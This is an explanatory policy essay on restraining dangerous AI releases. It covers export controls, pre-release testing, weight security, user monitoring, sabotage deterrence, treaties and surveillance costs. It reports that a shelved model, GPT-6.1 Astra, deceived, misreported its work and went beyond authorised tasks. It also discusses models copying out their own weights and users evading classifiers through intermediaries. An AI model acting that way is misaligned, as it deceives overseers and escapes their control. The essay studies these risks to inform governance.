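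*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A later analysis, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that this knowledge can either raise or lower the danger. Teams may cut more corners if they learn that the race is close, and fewer if they learn that the gap is wide. Inspections that publish every developer's progress could therefore make a close race more dangerous.

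A minimum level of precaution that applies to every team slows them all equally, so no team falls behind by complying. If the minimum were 0.9, on a scale where 1 means no risk of disaster, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%. If the minimum applied only to the leading team, a team behind it could overtake it by taking fewer precautions.

### Testing before release

The US government mostly relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare argued in October that the government's actions that summer had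 created a licensing system in practice.

Some binding rules apply as well. OpenAI (2026) says its safety and security practices must meet legal requirements that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments go further and require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results.

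A developer's own tests can stop a launch. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It was also better at finishing difficult work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

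This is good evidence that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes hold back a product. However, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. It could also have withdrawn the model later, because it did not plan to publish the weights. A developer that publishes weights has more reason to be careful, but if testing is voluntary, it can skip the tests and release the model anyway.

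### Export licences for models

The June order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first US export control on an AI model itself, rather than on the chips that train it. The Commerce Department sent the order as an unpublished letter, which required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use the models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it cut off everyone.

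A second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions (National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). The legal basis is doubtful. According to an analysis in Lawfare, export law has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to cover it.

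The order showed how quickly a government can stop a closed model, but also the limits of doing so in one country. According to another Lawfare article, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any company could download it and run it anywhere.

The January 2025 American export rule required licences for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The government never enforced this control, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November chip rule removed it.

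China's government proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. Developers would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model used at least 10^26 training operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on some public measure. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. A developer could stay below that threshold by making its next model slightly smaller, but the top-ten test is broad and vague, and might still cover the model. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft would also ban exports of some AI that writes and adapts malicious code.

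China's draft export controls would probably do little to stop publication. They exempt technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk thinks gives companies a reason to rush out new models before the rule is final. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) says the ministry also plans automatic licences for open-source releases. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, but registration is not permission. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

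Export controls lose most of their force once the weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026, Lawfare) argues that they can then work only at the right chokepoints. Licensing depends on an exporter who has to apply for a licence. Before publication, that exporter is the developer, which the government can find and fine. Afterwards, someone in Brazil can download the file from a server in Singapore and pass it to a friend in Kenya without involving the developer. Hardware remains a possible chokepoint because every copy needs chips to run on, but running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

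### Keeping the weights secure

Developers have to secure a model before they decide whether to release it. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, but its weights still exist, and anyone who stole them would have a model that its developer considered unfit for the public.

The developer is the main enforcer. It can limit who has access to the weights, require two people to approve any copy, and watch for unusually large transfers. If it limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take two weeks instead of a few hours, and staff might notice in that time. Limits like these would also slow a model that tried to send out its own weights.

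The threat comes from insiders as well as outside hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues include employees who might leak a model for ideological reasons, and they recognise that strict security makes researchers less productive. An insider with permission to move the weights could get past the traffic limit by carrying them out on a disk. A state can also recruit or threaten an insider. Laws against theft may deter employees, but they do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

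### Watching the users of a closed model

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases it had detected over the previous nine months in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes what the company's safeguards caught and missed.

In one case, a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) blocked a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military institute. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary that forwarded refused requests to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities.

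In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on bird flu. Classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's most capable models, and the company judged that the weaker models had given only limited help.

The classifier did not block a third project, on the viral family that includes smallpox, because the application presented it as a way to weaken the viruses. Claude Opus 5 prepared the whole application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, so even a correct identity check on the account holder would not have revealed who was asking. The last two cases involved toxins that could have had medical uses.

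These cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company could not "assert that they intended harm". The same knowledge can help people make a vaccine or a weapon, and real weapon-makers are rare, so even a good filter mostly flags innocent people. If one biology user in 100,000 were planning a weapon, a filter that flagged 95% of them and 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 people per million users. Nine or ten of those flagged would be planning a weapon.

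Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company makes such errors less disruptive by sending blocked biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 instead of refusing them. The company says Opus 5 is less capable in biology, but Opus 5 also wrote the third application. Filters can hinder defenders too. After the July break-in, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used an open-weight model (CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

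Criminals can also pass as an honest customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Monitoring therefore works best against people who depend on one developer's model and cannot easily replace their accounts. The bird flu researcher had to use a weaker Claude, but nobody could have imposed that limit on a downloaded model.

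### After the weights are out

Authorities can still pursue people who use a published model to commit crimes. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) notes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models. It urges the British government to clarify how police investigative powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use such models. Police could seize a suspect's computer and read any saved records from the model, but they would first have to identify the suspect without a developer's help.

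Governments could also ban models that fail a safety review. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that reviews would otherwise have no force. It answers the objection that criminals would download banned models anyway by pointing out that governments ban guns even though some criminals still get them. This reply is sound if society can tolerate the harm from some misuse, because a ban would keep a dangerous model off major hosting sites and out of ordinary businesses, but it is much weaker if one user can cause a catastrophe.

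The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recommends punishing harmful conduct rather than restricting code. It questions how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American start-up had improved, or to a version hosted in Europe. A US ban might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

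### Slowing the whole field

If competition leads developers to cut corners, they might all do better under a rule that slows everyone. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. OpenAI has since promised to work for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make regulation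 serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, and they would benefit if the rules kept newcomers out. That is an objection to how the plan treats small developers, but it doesn't show that a wait would fail to reduce the danger. A more serious difficulty is that a 90-day wait that applied only to American laboratories could use up nearly their whole lead, because the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December.

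On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different rule. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which would be bad if training by reward teaches models to break a norm whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty.

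Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason, objects that the bill's definitions would cover existing systems. Even a well-drafted American ban would leave foreign developers free to continue.

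### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal for restraining states needs no international agreement. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that a state racing to dominate others with AI threatens its rivals, because it may be able to overpower them if it succeeds, and they suffer along with it if it loses control of the system. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly disrupting its training runs and, if that fails, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back.

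Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They would deal with terrorists separately, through controls on chips, weights and misuse.

The threat works only if rivals can recognise a dangerous project. A training run for a superintelligence may be harder to identify than a missile launch, because it may look much like a training run for a better office assistant. Suppose retaliation would harm a state a tenth as much as letting a rival's dangerous project succeed. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the state thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the project is dangerous. If the developer puts the chance at 2% and its rival puts it at 30%, their disagreement could lead to war. Hendrycks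 and colleagues themselves list defining the threshold, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the open-ended problems that have no clean technical solution.

Also, if a project's staff have copies of their work elsewhere, sabotage only delays the project. Once a developer has published a model, attacking a single data centre can no longer contain it.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

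MIRI wants governments to agree to a treaty that bans anyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that leaders who understood the danger would want to keep to the treaty, since breaking it would kill them too. They accept that some leaders might not be convinced, so the treaty would need monitoring and, as a last resort, military force against a country that pressed ahead.

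They imagine a coalition that might include the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain, and that would make its intentions unmistakable to prevent miscalculation. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for force. They think a delay of eighty years, about as long as the world has gone without a nuclear war since 1945, might be enough.

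A treaty has an advantage over unilateral sabotage, because every country would know beforehand what counts as a breach. But the Iranian example involved a strong state attacking a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. Nobody could threaten the United States or China like that without risking a nuclear war, so both would have to join willingly. Their governments would need to believe that superintelligence would mean almost certain death, and many informed people don't.

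Verification would also get harder every year as better training methods reduced the number of chips needed. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 advanced chips today and inspectors can reliably find any group of 10,000. If the number needed falls sixfold a year, a secret project could be too small to find reliably after about 15 months. A ban that also stopped research into better training methods would slow this decline, but inspectors would then have to monitor research as well as the sites where chips are kept.

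### Which routes remain open

Both designs act mainly on training, as the chip rules do, and do not affect open-weight models that have already been released. For each route by which a dangerous model or capability could spread, the table shows the rules and practices in place in the United States and China in early December 2026. The biggest gap is in the simplest route, publishing the weights, because neither country generally requires a developer to get permission first. There is also no rule that specifically forbids a company from matching a dangerous model through its own research.

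| Route | Chip controls | Testing before release | Security of weights | Monitoring of users | General rule that forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American developer publishes weights | No effect | Federal testing is voluntary | No effect | Ends with publication | None |
| A Chinese developer publishes weights | Slow its training | Mostly up to the developer | No effect | Ends with publication | None; China's draft foresees automatic licences |
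| Someone steals weights | Limit only very large-scale use | No effect | Main defence | No effect on the stolen copy | Laws against theft, which cannot recall copies |
| A rival trains on a closed model's answers | Slow some rivals | No effect | No effect | Can find and close accounts | Mainly the developer's terms of use |
| A rival reaches the same ability independently | Slow some rivals | Works only if the rival takes part | No effect | No effect | None |
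| A model copies itself to outside computers | Little effect | May reveal the tendency | Can block the transfer | May reveal the attempt | None aimed at the model itself |

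## What would it cost to enforce against every possible release?

To prevent every release of a dangerous model, governments would have to stop anyone, anywhere, from building, stealing or publishing one. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes two powers this kind of task would require. The first is preventive policing that can intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom no penalty would deter. The second is global governance strong enough to make every state police its people this closely. A single state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, could become a haven for the people other states were trying to stop.

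Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 a person each year, watching everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime.

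Bostrom says his hypothesis provides a reason to build a system of universal surveillance, and that this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He doesn't judge whether the world should build one, all things considered, and he deliberately gave the surveillance tag an Orwellian name. He says every state would have to watch its citizens continuously if a biological technology let one malicious user kill billions. Critics often overstate how far he endorses such surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes to him the view that even a small credence in his hypothesis requires surveillance of everyone on earth.

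But he thinks governments that waited for a clear threat could be too late. A surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning before an attack might be only hours or days.

### From data centres to private computers

With AI, enforcers can at first watch machines instead of people. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, describes a regime that bans training above a set amount of computing. Governments would move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. Inspectors might regularly interview leading researchers about their work. Everyone could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

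Enforcement has to cover more places as training gets cheaper. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden data centre could be before inspectors can no longer find it. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity.

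The table applies their figures to the earlier example of a dangerous training run, which needs 100,000 chips today and a sixth as many each year as the year before.

| Chips needed | When | Where they could be | What enforcers would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Today | A few very large data centres | Chip factories, chip sales and those data centres |
| 10,000 | After 15 months | Any of roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres | Also cooling equipment and electricity use worldwide |
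| 100 | After nearly 4 years | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, or a container anywhere | Also companies' server rooms and network traffic |
| 1 | After about 6½ years | Any home or office | Private computers and what people run on them |

The dates are very uncertain. Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement that range from threefold, which would put the last stage more than ten years away, to sixtyfold, which would put it less than three years away. Restrictions on research could delay it, but Barnett expects limits on computing to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

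Enforcers could have to watch small sites much sooner if developers split a training run among many small groups of chips, or if a model's weights were released. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), neither heat nor electricity use would reveal these small groups, so enforcers would have to rely on monitoring networks and on people who saw the equipment. After a release, enforcers would have to watch every small group of chips able to run the model, and a model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful.

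Enforcers today would start with incomplete information about who owns AI chips and where they are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the sites of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 100,000 chips, although it would be difficult to conceal.

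### Misses and false alarms

Once monitoring reaches individuals, nearly everyone it flags will be innocent, as with Anthropic's biology filters, but on a much larger scale. Suppose a billion people use AI and one in a million of them is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would catch 990 of the 1,000 dangerous users, miss ten, and flag about a million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each dangerous user caught.

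If one miss could be fatal, ten are far too many. Enforcers could make the monitor more sensitive, but if that reduced the misses to one and raised the false-alarm rate to 1%, they would have ten million innocent suspects. Or they could have people review the original alarms. If reviewers correctly cleared 99% of the innocent suspects and mistakenly cleared 1% of the dangerous ones, about 10,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion alongside 980 dangerous ones, but the misses would double to 20.

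Bostrom suggests that after losing a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Jailing everyone the monitor flagged, without review, would imprison ten times as many innocent people per plotter.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor checks each person only once. If it checks everyone daily, with an independent 0.1% chance of error each time, it will wrongly flag 31% of innocent users within a year. Collecting more data about each person doesn't necessarily help. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) explains that the more traits a system compares, the more innocent people match several of them by chance. Good test results can also mislead. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that tests contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic does.

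Reviewing alarms takes a lot of work even for a much smaller population. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) estimates that the European Union would need capacity for about 140,000 manual checks a day to screen air passengers, at the false-alarm rate the paper considers justifiable.

Reviewers can also make the wrong decision after a correct alarm. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user for promoting violence. Staff considered telling the police but saw no imminent and credible risk, so they only banned the account, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*. The following February, the user killed two relatives at home and then six people at a nearby school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces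 pressure* reports that the user had evaded the ban with a second account, and that OpenAI would refer such a case to the police under its revised rules.

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many were false alarms. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown expects stricter reporting to catch more innocent people. He recalls that automatic reports of child pornography caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the law professor Michael Geist says that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report their emails,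 and that he sees little difference with a chatbot.

### Abuse, tyranny and lost benefits

Bostrom himself names many of the dangers of strong surveillance. A despot could use it to crush a rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. People who know everything they say is recorded may stick to safe opinions. Building the system but leaving it switched off, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", would only partly avoid these dangers, because a later government could turn it on.

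In a chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan considered how long such a tyranny might last. In the extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Hitler lost a war, while Soviet and Chinese rule became milder after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a regime needs successors who still believe in it, but it can't isolate them from freer countries without falling dangerously behind those countries. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could shut out every alternative.

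Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. On Econlib (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for creating one. He also doubted that AI was a greater threat to anyone's life than air travel, but someone who takes the danger from AI more seriously could accept his account of tyranny and still favour strong enforcement. Nobody can measure how much a world enforcer would change the chance of lasting tyranny or of extinction. But suppose it raised the chance of lasting tyranny by ten percentage points, and a person considered that outcome half as bad as extinction. The enforcer would then have to lower the chance of extinction by more than five points to be worthwhile.

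*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a surveillance state could increase the danger even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered. Governments have committed the worst mass killings in history. A surveillance state would also have reason to suppress inventions that threatened its power, including some that might protect people, such as better vaccines. Bans can also fall hardest on harmless users. If governments banned a cheaper way of enriching uranium, power companies would comply while North Korea ignored the ban. These are good reasons to distrust an all-powerful state, but they count much less against limited controls. The essay acknowledges that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate policing of other risky technologies might help.

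Controlling hardware would concentrate AI in a few companies. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing from large cloud companies, whose data centres are easier to track. Hospitals, universities and start-ups would then depend on those companies for access to AI. Barnett also worries that AI companies will use their growing political influence to resist restraint, and the policy could strengthen some of those companies.

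The loss of benefits would depend on how well the monitoring worked. If states didn't trust it, they might have to switch off their chips and let rivals confirm they were off, which would deprive people of safe models along with dangerous ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions would have to keep getting harsher is most convincing here, because each new stage of monitoring would interfere with more harmless work.

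### Narrower monitoring

Defenders of enforcement reply that governments can avoid much of this by acting early. One company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one manufactures almost all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect tracking of new chips to keep working even as the number needed for a dangerous model falls. Barnett would require each new chip to confirm its location to function. These measures would track equipment without requiring anyone to read private conversations.

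Inspectors can also learn what a data centre is doing without seeing everything in it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 design by Yonadav Shavit in which chips store short cryptographic fingerprints of a model during training. The developer must later produce a training record that matches them, so inspectors can check whether the developer broke the rules without permanent access to its data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that simpler checks, such as security cameras, could be much less invasive than rerunning parts of a developer's work. It also says that monitoring the 50 largest data centres might be enough, but that inspectors would more likely need to cover much more over time.

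Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" for surveillance of people, in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information the job requires. If five bodies each had a 10% chance of approving an abuse, and they decided independently, all five would approve it once in 100,000 times. But if each also had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a justified search, together they would block about 23% of justified searches. Requiring every body's consent can therefore let a dangerous person through, which is tolerable for ordinary crime but not if a single miss is fatal.

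Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should prepare now. This case for acting early is weak in one respect, because the same uncertainty could justify further restrictions at almost any time. His immediate proposals are fairly modest, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities, and governments could adopt them without committing to the later stages.

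### An enforcer with the only powerful AI

An enforcer that watched billions of people would need AI to interpret the recordings, and probably better AI than anyone it might have to stop. If it kept that AI for itself, it would become the most dangerous possible source of a release. A thief or a disloyal official could steal the AI. The AI could also be misaligned, and it would already have cameras everywhere and a police force that acted on its alarms.

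Having one holder instead of many leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong. Over ten years, a single enforcer with an 18% yearly chance of causing a release would be about as likely to cause one as twenty independent developers with a 1% yearly chance each. But an enforcer would have to last much longer than ten years, and even at 1% a year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a century. Its failure might also be harder to survive, because nobody else would have comparable AI to resist it with. Bostrom accepts a version of this problem, warning that a world government would be a "single point of failure" if a harmful ideology captured it.

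A ban that applies to everyone avoids giving the enforcer a monopoly. Under Barnett's regime, nobody may train a catastrophically dangerous system, not even the governments that carry out inspections. Inspectors would need satellites, cameras and engineers, but not a superintelligence, and they would not have to answer to one world government. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and rival states could similarly inspect each other's data centres.

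Rival governments can feasibly inspect each other's AI chips while the chips are in a few hundred large buildings. But if dangerous models could run on private computers, foreign inspectors couldn't search the millions of homes that have them. Each government would have to watch its own citizens and ask its rivals to trust the results. That surveillance would give it the means to abuse its power at home, and it would be strongly tempted to exempt its own laboratories.
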